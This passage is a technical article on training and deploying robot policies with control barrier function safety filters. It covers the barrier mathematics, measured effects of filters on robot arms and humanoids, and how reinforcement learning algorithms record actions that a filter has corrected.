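# Robot policies trained with a control barrier function filter in the loop

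## Control barrier functions, safety filters and learned policies

A safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. At every control step, the controller outputs an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. In a control barrier function (CBF) filter, a function of the robot's state determines which actions count as safe. Control theorists introduced these functions in their present form in 2014, and engineers have since applied them to cars, drones, robot arms and walking robots, often as the final check on a hand-designed controller.

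Many newer robot controllers are policies, neural networks that turn sensor readings into actions. Engineers train them by trial and error in simulation, which doesn't guarantee that a walking robot will keep its toes clear of a stair or that an arm will keep its gripper off a table. A filter can provide a guarantee to the extent that its model of the robot is right. Engineers can add the filter after training, or run it during training as well, so that the policy gathers all its experience with the filter correcting its actions. Running the filter during training can prevent crashes and speed up learning, but it can also produce a policy that works only with the filter in place. Researchers have studied these effects on humanoids and robot arms, though many of the cleanest experiments use small drones, simulated spacecraft or a point moving in a plane.

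### The barrier condition

Let q be the part of the robot's state that matters for safety, such as the position of a foot. The designer chooses a smooth function h(q) that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a round obstacle, h can be the distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius. The safe set consists of all states with h(q) ≥ 0. In this literature, a controller is safe if it makes this set forward invariant, meaning that every motion that starts in the set stays in it.

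The mathematician Nagumo found a test for forward invariance in the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount: h must not be falling at any point where it equals zero. The test puts no limit on behaviour away from the boundary, so a robot could race towards a wall and have to stop dead on arrival. Some earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and forbade h to fall anywhere. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticizes that rule as too restrictive inside the safe set, and it is easy to see why: a robot three metres from a wall could never move closer to it. The modern condition lies between the two:

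dh/dt ≥ −α h(q)

Here α is a positive number with the unit "per second". Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it must not fall at all. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) interprets the condition as a requirement to slow down on the way to the boundary and stop there. If h always fell at the maximum permitted rate, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, and the condition keeps h on or above that curve. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot slightly outside the boundary, h becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so the condition forces h to rise again.

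A function h is a control barrier function only if, at every relevant state, the robot has some action that satisfies the condition. The general theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. The linear form is common in robot learning because it has only one parameter to tune.

### The nearest safe action

Suppose first that the action is a velocity, which the robot carries out at once. The rate of change of h is then the dot product of its gradient ∇h with that velocity. Write u for the proposed action, which the policy outputs, and v for the executed action, which the robot carries out. The filter solves a small optimization problem at each step:

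minimize ‖v − u‖² subject to ∇h(q)·v ≥ −α h(q)

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the cost is quadratic in the unknown v and the constraint is linear in it. With one constraint the safe velocities fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest safe point to an unsafe u lies straight across that boundary. The solution therefore has a closed form:

v = u + max(0, −αh − ∇h·u) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

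The term inside the maximum is the amount by which the proposed action falls short of the condition. If it is zero or negative, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough motion along ∇h, the direction in which h grows fastest, to meet the condition. The difference v − u is called the correction, and a step with a nonzero correction is called an intervention.

If a gripper is 0.10 m from a wall, h is the distance to the wall and α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 m/s. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the wall, the filter cuts this to 0.2 m/s, a correction of 0.3 m/s. If the policy also commands 0.4 m/s along the wall, the filter leaves that component unchanged, because the gradient of h points straight away from the wall. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s towards the wall, the filter starts correcting it 0.25 m from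 the wall. From 0.10 m, the gap shrinks to 3.7 cm after half a second and 1.4 cm after a full second, when the permitted speed is below 3 cm/s, and the gripper never reaches the wall.

With α = 5, the same proposal at the same distance would pass uncorrected, while with α = 1 the limit would be 0.1 m/s. A smaller α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Under the original limit, the filter would reduce proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 2 m/s to the same 0.2 m/s. This many-to-one mapping, called action aliasing, becomes a problem when a learning algorithm has to distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

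In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) simulate 4,096 robots in parallel during training and apply the closed-form solution to each, which avoids running a numerical solver at every step. The formula does not apply directly when there are several constraints. One solution is to define h as the smallest of several distances, so that only the nearest obstacle or wall matters at any moment. Yang and colleagues do this for a point robot in a walled square. A digital controller also acts only at intervals. For a point robot, they prove that the guarantee then holds up to an error that shrinks as the time step gets shorter.

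### Position limits on torque-controlled robots

The wall example assumed that the filter could set the gripper's velocity directly, but a motor produces torque, which causes acceleration, so the velocity takes time to change. The first derivative of the distance to the wall is the current velocity, which the torque applied at this instant has not yet affected. The torque appears only in the second derivative. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before the action appears. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter to a robot arm and a humanoid. Their joint velocity limits have relative degree one, while joint position limits and distances between parts that could collide have relative degree two. According to Ames and colleagues, most safety constraints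 on robots have a relative degree higher than one.

If the gripper is 0.10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s, and the arm can brake at no more than 1 m/s², the gripper needs 0.125 m to stop. It will hit the wall, although h is still positive. Cohen and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set, which contains every state that does not yet violate the limit, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can keep respecting it. Distance alone describes the constraint set, but a barrier for the safe set must also account for speed.

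The usual remedy, the exponential CBF, applies the barrier idea twice. Define a second function h₁ = dh/dt + α₁h, which is nonnegative exactly when the first-order condition holds. Then require h₁ itself to obey a barrier condition with its own rate α₂. Written out, this becomes

d²h/dt² + (α₁ + α₂) dh/dt + α₁α₂ h ≥ 0

The inequality is linear in acceleration, and therefore in torque, so the quadratic program still applies. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, a gripper 0.10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 0.2 m/s must brake at 0.4 m/s² or harder.

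The guarantee requires that both h and h₁ be nonnegative at the start. If the gripper enters at 0.5 m/s, h₁ is −0.3. The condition then requires braking at 1.6 m/s², but even if the gripper brakes exactly as hard as the condition requires from then on, it touches the wall a third of a second later. Torque limits can also leave the program with no solution that satisfies both those limits and the barrier condition. According to Muraccioli and colleagues, the formal guarantee then lapses and safety depends on fallback mechanisms.

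Crossing stepping stones is a more intricate example. A walking robot must land its foot within a few centimetres, but this requirement applies only at the end of the step, while a barrier has to hold at every instant. In a simulation of the biped DURUS, Ames and colleagues therefore keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside a smaller one, so that it lands on the stone. Both barriers depend on the foot's position, so both need the second-order condition.

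### Reduced-order models

A barrier for the full robot must in general depend on all of its states. An engineer can find a suitable combination of angle and speed by hand for an inverted pendulum, but Cohen and colleagues consider this potentially intractable for a humanoid with dozens of joint positions and velocities and changing ground contacts. Most filters for complex robots therefore use a reduced-order model, which keeps only the quantities relevant to safety. Such a model can represent a legged robot as a point that moves in the plane at the commanded velocity, or a wheeled robot as a unicycle with a speed and a turning rate. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) treats a robot arm's joint velocities as if the filter could set them directly. The filter computes a safe velocity for the reduced-order model, and a lower-level controller makes the real robot follow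 it.

The position limit again has relative degree one, but safety now depends on how well the lower-level controller tracks the safe velocity. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this arrangement is safe. Suppose that the gap between the robot's actual velocity and the safe velocity shrinks at an exponential rate λ. The full robot stays safe if λ is greater than α and the initial velocity error is small enough for the robot's distance from the limit. The first condition means that the robot must correct its velocity faster than the filter lets it approach the obstacle. The gripper with α = 2 per second needs a velocity controller whose errors decay faster than e^(−2t). A designer who does not know λ can start with α near zero and raise it step by step, but a low α keeps the robot further from obstacles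 than necessary.

Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, note that the rate λ is often unavailable for a robot's built-in velocity controller, and they estimate it from data. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, treat a wider class of systems, in which the fast inner part and the slow outer part influence each other. Their result requires inner dynamics that settle fast enough and a barrier condition with a margin, dh/dt ≥ −αh + η with η positive, so that a robot at the boundary must move inward instead of merely halting. A learned walking policy has no proven settling rate or proven bound on its tracking error, so for legged robots these theorems are more useful for guiding tuning than for certifying safety.

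### Other safety filters

Some of the evidence on training with a filter comes from filters that don't use control barrier functions. A model predictive safety filter, such as the one for race cars in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), predicts the robot's motion over a short horizon to decide whether to allow or change the proposed action. Backup-controller switching, which Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) review in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulates briefly running the policy and then a fixed rescue manoeuvre, such as braking. If the simulated run fails, the filter hands control to that manoeuvre. A discrete shield works on a finite list of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation. Their shield then either offers the learner only the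 safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice after the learner has made it.

These filters differ in how much they change the policy's action when they intervene. A CBF filter changes it as little as its constraint allows, whereas a backup switch discards it, so a finding about one kind of filter may not apply to another. Backup CBFs combine the two approaches. They use the simulated rescue manoeuvre only to define the safe set, then solve a quadratic program for the safe action nearest to the policy's. They are appealing because they account for the robot's input limits, which Kim and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to building a CBF.

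### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts on its environment and at each step receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. A walking robot might earn reward for matching a commanded speed and lose some for falling. Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Most policies in this field are trained with a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return from a given state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Yang and colleagues use, collects a batch of experience, compares each action's outcome with the critic's estimate, and makes the better actions more likely, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.

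During training, the policy samples actions from a distribution around its average action, because it can only learn about actions it tries. At deployment, it normally outputs the average action itself. A policy whose average action is safe can therefore still sample unsafe actions throughout training, which a filter will correct.

Training takes place in simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can fall without damage. Engineers often vary friction, masses or disturbances between copies (domain randomization) so that the policy tolerates differences between simulator and hardware. The policy usually outputs target joint positions, which a simple feedback controller converts into torques. Muraccioli and colleagues stress that the policy learns the combined effect of its commands and this controller, so the two cannot be treated separately. Similarly, a policy trained with a filter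 in the loop learns to act on a robot with the filter attached.

### The choices in training and deployment

A designer chooses whether the filter corrects actions during training, whether the reward includes a correction penalty, and whether the filter is on when the finished policy runs on the robot. The correction penalty is a term subtracted from the reward when the filter intervenes, often in proportion to the squared size of the correction. Here, penalty-only training means that the program computes the correction and subtracts the penalty but still executes the unsafe action. Filter-aware training means that the filter corrects the actions during training, with or without a penalty. Post-hoc filtering means adding a filter to a policy that trained without one.

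| Filter in training | Penalty in training | Filter at deployment | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| off | off | on | Post-hoc filtering |
| off | on | off | Penalty-only training |
| off | on | on | Penalty-only training, then post-hoc filtering |
| on | off | on | Filter-aware training, filter kept |
| on | off | off | Filter-aware training, filter removed |
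| on | on | on | Filter-aware training with penalty, filter kept |
| on | on | off | Filter-aware training with penalty, filter removed |

Filter dependence is the fall in safety or task success when the filter is removed from a policy trained with it. Yang and colleagues test this on a point robot, using policies trained with the filter, both with and without a penalty. They compare the results with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalty-only training, which covers six of the eight rows. The other two rows add a filter to a policy trained without one, so their experiment can show what a filter-trained policy loses without its filter, but not whether training with the filter is better than adding it afterwards.

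## Adding a filter after the policy has been trained

Post-hoc filtering is the baseline for judging filter-aware training. Engineers can add an obstacle to the filter or tighten a joint limit on the day of deployment without retraining the policy. The drawback is that the policy was trained only on a robot that carried out its actions unchanged, and the filter sometimes changes them.

How much a filter added after training reduces task performance depends mostly on how far its corrections move the robot from the path the policy would have taken. In tests so far, filters that enforce joint and torque limits have reduced performance little, while filters that push an arm around an obstacle have sometimes made the task fail.

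### Joint and torque limits on an arm and a humanoid

Acc-CBF-QP, the filter that Muraccioli and colleagues built, solves a quadratic program whose unknowns are the robot's joint accelerations. The equations of motion make torque a linear function of acceleration:

τ = M a + c − d

Here a is the vector of accelerations, M is the inertia matrix, c collects gravity and velocity-dependent forces, and d is an estimate of outside forces and modelling errors, which an observer updates from the robot's own motion. Torque limits therefore become linear constraints on a. The remaining limits are barrier conditions. For a joint at angle θ, turning at speed ω towards its upper limit, they read

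acceleration ≤ λ(ω_max − ω)

acceleration ≤ (λ²/4ζ²)(θ_max − θ) − λω

The velocity limit is a first-order condition with rate λ. The position limit is an exponential CBF whose two rates sum to λ, with a damping ratio ζ ≥ 1 to prevent overshoot. If λ is 10 per second and ζ is 1, a joint 0.1 rad from its limit and approaching it at 0.5 rad/s must decelerate by at least 2.5 rad/s². Self-collision uses the same type of condition as the position limit, with h equal to the distance between two body parts minus a safety margin.

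The filter then needs a way to measure how close its torques are to the policy's command. Let τ_RL be the torques that the policy's joint targets would produce. TorqueTask minimizes the change in torque, ‖τ − τ_RL‖², while FDTask minimizes the resulting change in acceleration, ‖M⁻¹(τ − τ_RL)‖², where M is the inertia matrix. Both give the same result when no constraint is active. When a constraint is active, FDTask allows large torque changes where inertia is high, because they have little effect on the motion. On the humanoid, FDTask changed the torques by 12.4 Nm on average and TorqueTask by 2.6 Nm. FDTask followed the policy's accelerations 14% more closely in simulation, but only 1% more closely on the real robot. FDTask depends more on the inertia matrix, and the manufacturer's model of the humanoid was off by more than 8 kg before the researchers partly corrected it.

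Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, running a publicly available reaching policy trained without safety limits. The arm moved between two targets 200 mm apart for ten cycles. No limit affected the motion, and statistical tests showed that any deviation added by the filter was below 0.5 mm. The researchers then replaced the training posture with the manufacturer's default. The policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but the filter kept the arm within all its limits with either measure of closeness.

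The second robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, was a harder case. Its walking policy already came from a safe reinforcement learning method, which may end a training episode early whenever the policy breaks a limit. Training covered limits on joint positions, torques and collisions between the ankles, and the filter added limits on joint velocities and other self-collisions. In runs of about a minute on the real robot, the policy alone had 10.04 violations per second. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.80 with TorqueTask and 1.32 with FDTask.

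The barrier conditions contributed less to the improvement than the total suggests. Of the 10.04 violations per second without the filter, 8.97 were of torque limits, which a program can enforce by clipping the command. The filter eliminated these, along with the 0.02 per second of joint position. The remaining violations were all of joint velocity, which fell from 1.05 per second to 0.80 with TorqueTask but rose to 1.32 with FDTask. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect the observer, whose estimate lags behind the sudden forces of a foot strike, and they derive an error bound that a later section explains. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, both versions eliminated violations.

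The researchers tested the filter's effect on walking only in simulation, with 200 trials per controller. The robot walked on flat ground under aggressive speed commands, and a trial ended when it fell, collided with itself or clearly exceeded a joint limit. The policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended in a violation. With the filter, the median rose to 2.96 seconds for FDTask and 3.10 seconds for TorqueTask, and every trial ended in a fall. When violations were ignored, the unfiltered policy took about as long to fall as the filtered one. The filter therefore prevented violations but did not improve the robot's balance.

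On uneven ground, the median survival time was 10 to 11 seconds for every controller. This was the only setting where the constraints sometimes conflicted and left the program with no solution, at a rate of about 5% for TorqueTask and 11% for FDTask. The researchers tried two fallbacks: damping the joints, and returning to the policy's own torques, clipped to the motor limits. Neither significantly changed survival.

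### Filtering what goes into a walking policy

Acc-CBF-QP changes the policy's outputs. Many walking policies for legged robots take a command as input, such as a velocity to follow, so a filter can correct that command instead. If the corrected velocity lies in the range used in training, the policy has been trained to follow it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, put a CBF filter of this kind on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their reduced-order model treats the robot as a point with a heading that moves exactly as commanded. A walking humanoid doesn't, so they recorded about six minutes of walking for each of two controllers and trained a generative network on the difference between commanded and actual motion. From the last four states and commands, the network predicts a distribution of likely errors. SHIELD subtracts the average error from the command, which improves tracking,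 and then applies a barrier condition suited to discrete time steps and random disturbances:

E[h at the next step] ≥ α h now

In this form, α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value makes the filter more cautious, the opposite of its effect in the continuous-time condition. The user chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, and the program computes the α that achieves it. The condition also becomes stricter when the predicted errors are more spread out. The guarantee is probabilistic, covers a single obstacle, and assumes the network has learned the errors correctly.

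In the hardware tests, a path planner guided the robot past fixed obstacles. Without a filter, the robot made contact with them because it tracked the planned path imperfectly. With an ordinary discrete-time CBF, which had no learned model of the errors, the robot either collided or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, the robot got past the obstacles, and it also avoided pedestrians outdoors. The comparison is largely qualitative, so it supports the design but doesn't show how often SHIELD would fail.

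A velocity command doesn't specify where a robot's feet land, which matters when the robot has to step between cables and packages on the floor. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the foot positions that a planner sends to the walking policy of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It uses a predictive safety filter, not a CBF filter, and simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model and the actual policy. If the simulation shows a collision, an optimizer samples hundreds of alternative foot placements, simulates each, and moves the plan towards those that stay safe and still serve the task.

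In simulated clutter, Shield-Loco left about 30 time steps per episode with the robot touching an obstacle. A CBF filter and a reachability filter, both modelling the robot as a unicycle, left more and also changed the footsteps more. Because these filters used a much cruder model, the result is better evidence about reduced-order models in clutter than about CBFs. Most of Shield-Loco's remaining contacts came from legs swinging through the air and from extra steps that the policy took between safe footholds. With the best optimizer, doubling the iterations from three to six raised contacts from about 29 to 46, because planning took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26 and the robot had moved on by the time the plan was ready. Shield-Loco has no formal guarantee, and it needs to know the shape and position of every obstacle in advance.

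### States missing from the training data

Manipulation policies are often trained by imitation learning. A person steers the arm through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded camera images and joint positions. This procedure does not teach the network what to do in situations that do not appear in the demonstrations.

Suppose that in every demonstration the arm carries a sponge straight to a basket, and that at deployment a bottle stands in the way. The policy outputs a motion straight ahead. A CBF filter removes the part of that motion that approaches the bottle too fast and leaves the sideways part, so the gripper slides to one side. After a second, it may be 10 cm from any recorded path. The camera now shows the basket from an unfamiliar angle, and the policy's next action is partly extrapolated from the training data.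 If the obstacle moves towards the arm, as a person's hand might, the barrier condition can require the arm to retreat, which takes it even further from the demonstrations.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift between two distributions of states: p₀, which the demonstrations cover, and p_S, which the robot visits with the filter on. The policy learned to act well on p₀ but has to act well on p_S. Reinforcement learning can produce the same mismatch. In one drone experiment, covered in the section on penalties, return fell after the researchers added a filter to a finished policy. Walking policies trained under random pushes have at least practised recovering from unplanned motion, unlike policies that have only seen successful demonstrations.

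### Measured losses on robot arms

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a real Franka arm with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motions. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct route. The filter was a CBF quadratic program that kept an ellipsoid around the gripper clear of another around the obstacle.

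In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a CBF filter on diffusion policies. These policies generate a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, by starting with a random sequence and gradually removing noise from it. In simulation, the arm lifted or placed objects while a sphere moved around on the table. In the real-world test, a Franka arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area.

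Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a CBF filter with π0.5 on a simulated Franka. The filter protects five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks a hazard that may move.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled collision checks instead of a CBF. It samples joint positions in a region around the current one, checks them for collisions in a simulator, and cuts away the unsafe parts until a statistical test accepts the remaining region as almost entirely collision-free. It then shortens the proposed action to fit that region while keeping its direction, a technique called action masking. If the test doesn't pass in time, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

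| Source | Robot and task | Filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real Franka, sponge, π0.5 | CBF | 30% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real Franka, drawer, π0.5 | CBF | 45% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real Franka, sponge, GR00T | CBF | 35% | 40% |
| Huang and colleagues | Real Franka, drawer, GR00T | CBF | 70% | 40% |
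| Römer and colleagues | Simulated arm, average of three tasks | CBF | 70% | 4% |
| Römer and colleagues | Real Franka, sorting near a person | CBF | 77% | 43% |
| Agarwal | Simulated Franka, moving hazards | CBF | 63% | 61% |
| Beaudin and colleagues | Simulated Franka, cluttered bin | Action masking | 73% | 66% |
| Beaudin and colleagues | Real xArm7, obstacle on the path | Action masking | 52% | 44% |

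These figures include completed tasks in which the robot hit something. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, every unfiltered run ended in a collision, so the filter raised the rate of safe success from zero to 5% or 40%. Each of their figures comes from 20 runs, and the small gain with GR00T on the sponge task is a difference of one run.

In the simulated tasks of Römer and colleagues, the unfiltered policy succeeded 91% of the time with its usual controller. The filtered versions controlled the arm through joint angles, and that conversion alone lowered success to 70%, so 70% is the fair baseline for judging the filters. The CBF filter still eliminated nearly all of the remaining successes. Recorded gripper paths from the real arm show the cause directly. The CBF filter often pushed the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to return.

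Agarwal's result looks like a counterexample, because collisions fell from 66% of episodes to 27% without a significant change in task success, though the data do not rule out a small loss. One likely reason is that the hazards were objects not involved in the task, such as a glass that the forearm might knock over, and did not always block the route. The filter corrected only about a quarter of the steps. It also executes the policy's action unchanged when its optimization problem has no solution.

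On a second set of scenes with stationary hazards, adding the filter left the overall failure rate near 40%, but fewer of the failures involved a collision. Almost every failed episode had included one before the filter was added. Episodes that were safe but unfinished rose from 1.5% to 22%, so more than half of the failures with the filter occurred without a collision.

Beaudin and colleagues found that the X-Safe filter moderately reduced performance but greatly improved safety. In the simulated bin, the robot was in collision during 31% of time steps without X-Safe and 0.04% with it. RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachability analysis, cut success to 53% on the same task. The real arm collided in every run without X-Safe and in none of 25 runs with it, but the average successful run took 97 seconds instead of 54. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy pushed the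 arm towards the obstacle and the fallback controller pushed it away again, similar to the chattering described in a later section but slower. When Beaudin and colleagues made the fallback controller stop the arm instead, success in simulation dropped from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

A CBF filter can also increase task success if the demonstrations contain the safe alternative. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on both safe and unsafe ways of picking up an open bag of sweets. Since nobody can write down a formula for spilling, they learned the barrier function from labelled camera images. Their filter samples thousands of actions and picks one close to the policy's that keeps the learned barrier value high enough. It has no formal guarantee, but it prevented every spill in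 60 trials and raised successful pickups from 38% to 80%. A filter that switched to a separate safety policy whenever it classified an action as unsafe also prevented every spill, but left success at 38% because the robot often didn't lift the bag.

Even the CBF filter left the robot stalled in 60% of trials from one of the three starting positions. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to corrections that took the robot outside the policy's training data.

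### Staying on the path, or widening the data

If a filter does harm by taking the robot off the demonstrated path, it can be restricted to slowing the robot down. Römer and colleagues do this with PACS, which uses reachability analysis and braking instead of a CBF. PACS turns each chunk of actions into a smooth trajectory through the same points. Up to a thousand times a second, it checks whether the robot could continue briefly and then stop on that trajectory before reaching any place where the person might be. If not, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The policy receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs don't show whether the arm is moving at full speed, slowed or stopped. In the sorting task, PACS had a success rate of 80%, compared with 43% for the CBF filter and 77% with no filter.

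A CBF filter can be restricted in the same way. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies one to a diffusion planner for driving, but keeps the planned steering angle and lets the filter change only the acceleration. This suggests that the losses come more from the direction of the corrections than from the barrier condition.

Braking works when the obstacle will eventually move, but a robot that may only slow down will wait forever behind a stationary obstacle, such as a bottle. For such cases, Huang and colleagues kept the filter unchanged and varied the demonstrations. They replaced repeated direct motions with the same number of varied ones, some curved and some offset to the left or right, with no obstacle present. With the CBF filter on, safe success rose to 65% to 75% across the two models and two tasks. Demonstrations of passing above, left and right of an actual obstacle did slightly better,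 at 75% to 90%.

They support the idea with a short proof. Let p₁ be the distribution of states in the new demonstrations and β their share of the data. With D as the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, the triangle inequality gives

D(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) D(p₀, p_S) + β D(p₁, p_S)

If the new demonstrations resemble filtered operation more than the old ones do, adding any proportion of them brings the dataset closer to filtered operation. The proof applies only to coverage, not success, and it treats p_S as fixed even though a retrained policy will visit different states. The experiments provide stronger evidence, since success rose when the demonstrations included more routes around the obstacle and the dataset size stayed the same.

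The policy still needed the filter after training on broader data. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on the varied motions and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. These rates fell to 50% and 35% when the obstacles differed from those in training. Their method also relies on people to guess which detours a filter will cause. Beaudin and colleagues propose training or fine-tuning the policy with the filter running, so that its training includes the corrected states.

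## What the learning algorithm sees when a filter corrects its actions

Running the filter during training adds the corrected states to the policy's experience. It also means that the action the policy chose can differ from the action that moved the robot, though reinforcement learning algorithms normally treat them as the same. The program has to attribute each outcome to one of the two actions, and the wrong choice can update the policy in the wrong direction.

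### One training step

The gripper is again 0.10 m from a wall, with α = 2 per second and a control step of 0.02 s. The policy receives the gripper's position as its observation and proposes 0.5 m/s towards the wall. The filter replaces this with 0.2 m/s, so the simulator moves the gripper 4 mm instead of 10 mm. The program calculates the reward for that movement and stores a record of the step. Once it has enough records, it updates the policy and the critic.

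A standard record contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter reduces the policy's chosen velocity from 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s, the reward and the next state result from the lower velocity. In each record, Yang and colleagues store three versions of the next position: where the proposed velocity would have taken the robot, where the corrected velocity should take it, and where it ended up in the simulator.

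*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record the action for learning. The program can store (1) the proposed action, (2) the proposed action with a correction penalty in the reward, (3) the executed action, or (4) two records for each intervention, one with the proposed action and a penalty and one with the executed action. The survey lists eight general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Seven learn from the proposed action, four of them with a penalty. The eighth is *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), an early method with a CBF filter in the training loop. It updates the policy around the safe controller that ran, because the unfiltered proposal would have led to a collision.

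### Why PPO needs the proposed action

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means that it learns only from actions sampled by the current policy, or by the version that collected the latest batch. Like its relatives, it builds on a simple rule for changing the policy's parameters:

change ∝ A × ∇ log π(u | s)

Here π(u | s) is the probability density that the policy assigns to action u in state s. The advantage A is the outcome minus the critic's estimate. The rule makes an action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Its average update points in the right direction only if u is the action the policy sampled.

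Suppose the policy samples speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (u − mean)/0.2², where u is the stored speed. For a sample of 0.5 m/s this is zero, so the step should not change the mean. If the program stores the executed speed of 0.2 m/s instead, the derivative is −7.5. A positive advantage then moves the mean strongly towards 0.2 m/s, and a negative one moves it towards higher speeds, further from the safe range.

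The executed actions also have no ordinary probability density. About 93% of this policy's samples exceed 0.2 m/s, and the filter turns every one of them into exactly 0.2 m/s, which creates a spike at the limit. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove that the program can avoid this density altogether. With v as the executed action and J as the expected return with the filter on, the correct gradient is

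∇J = E[ ∇ log π(u | s) A(s, v) ]

The formula uses the probability of the proposed action and the advantage of the executed one. The proof replaces the filter with a smooth approximation that never sends two nearby proposals to the same action. The density of executed actions is then the density of proposals multiplied by a factor that measures how much the filter stretches or squeezes the space of actions. This factor does not depend on the policy's parameters, so differentiating with respect to them removes it. As the approximation approaches the real filter, the result becomes the formula above.

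In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) follow the same rule for a small drone with a predictive safety filter. For on-policy algorithms, they store the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

### What off-policy methods gain and risk

Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse old experience from a large buffer. Their critic estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Since the actions in the buffer don't have to come from the current policy, the program can store the actions the robot executed after the filter's correction.

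Records of executed actions have the advantage of describing the robot itself. If a command of 0.2 m/s moved the gripper 4 mm, it would have done so with or without a filter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions because the critic would otherwise assign outcomes to actions the robot never carried out. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allow either choice for off-policy methods, and note that storing the executed action amounts to treating the filter as an expert to learn from.

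The buffer then contains no actions that the filter would reject, so the critic has to extrapolate its value for 0.5 m/s. If that value is too high, the policy will move towards 0.5 m/s. To avoid this, the program has to filter every proposed action before the critic evaluates it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so in a version of SAC. The buffer holds both the proposed and the executed action, but the critic learns from the executed one. When the program calculates the critic's training target, it also filters the action that the policy would take next. SAC's bonus for randomness still uses the probability of the proposed action. A separate penalty moves the proposals towards actions that already satisfy the barrier condition.

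The textbook's objection to storing proposed actions does not apply if the critic is meant to model the robot and filter together. For that combined system, proposing 0.5 m/s is an action with a definite outcome. Mixing proposed and executed actions causes problems, for instance when the critic is trained on executed actions and then evaluated at unfiltered proposals. PPO largely avoids this because its critic takes only the state as input.

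### The filtered environment

The filtered environment is the robot and filter treated as one system. When the policy proposes action u in state s, the filter executes φ(s, u), so the next state and reward are those that φ(s, u) would produce on the robot without the filter. A standard learning algorithm can train in this environment without modification.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ask whether safety filtering limits how good the final policy can be. They start from the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the robot safe forever, whatever disturbances occur. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in that set. A perfect filter, also called least-restrictive, always executes a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe.

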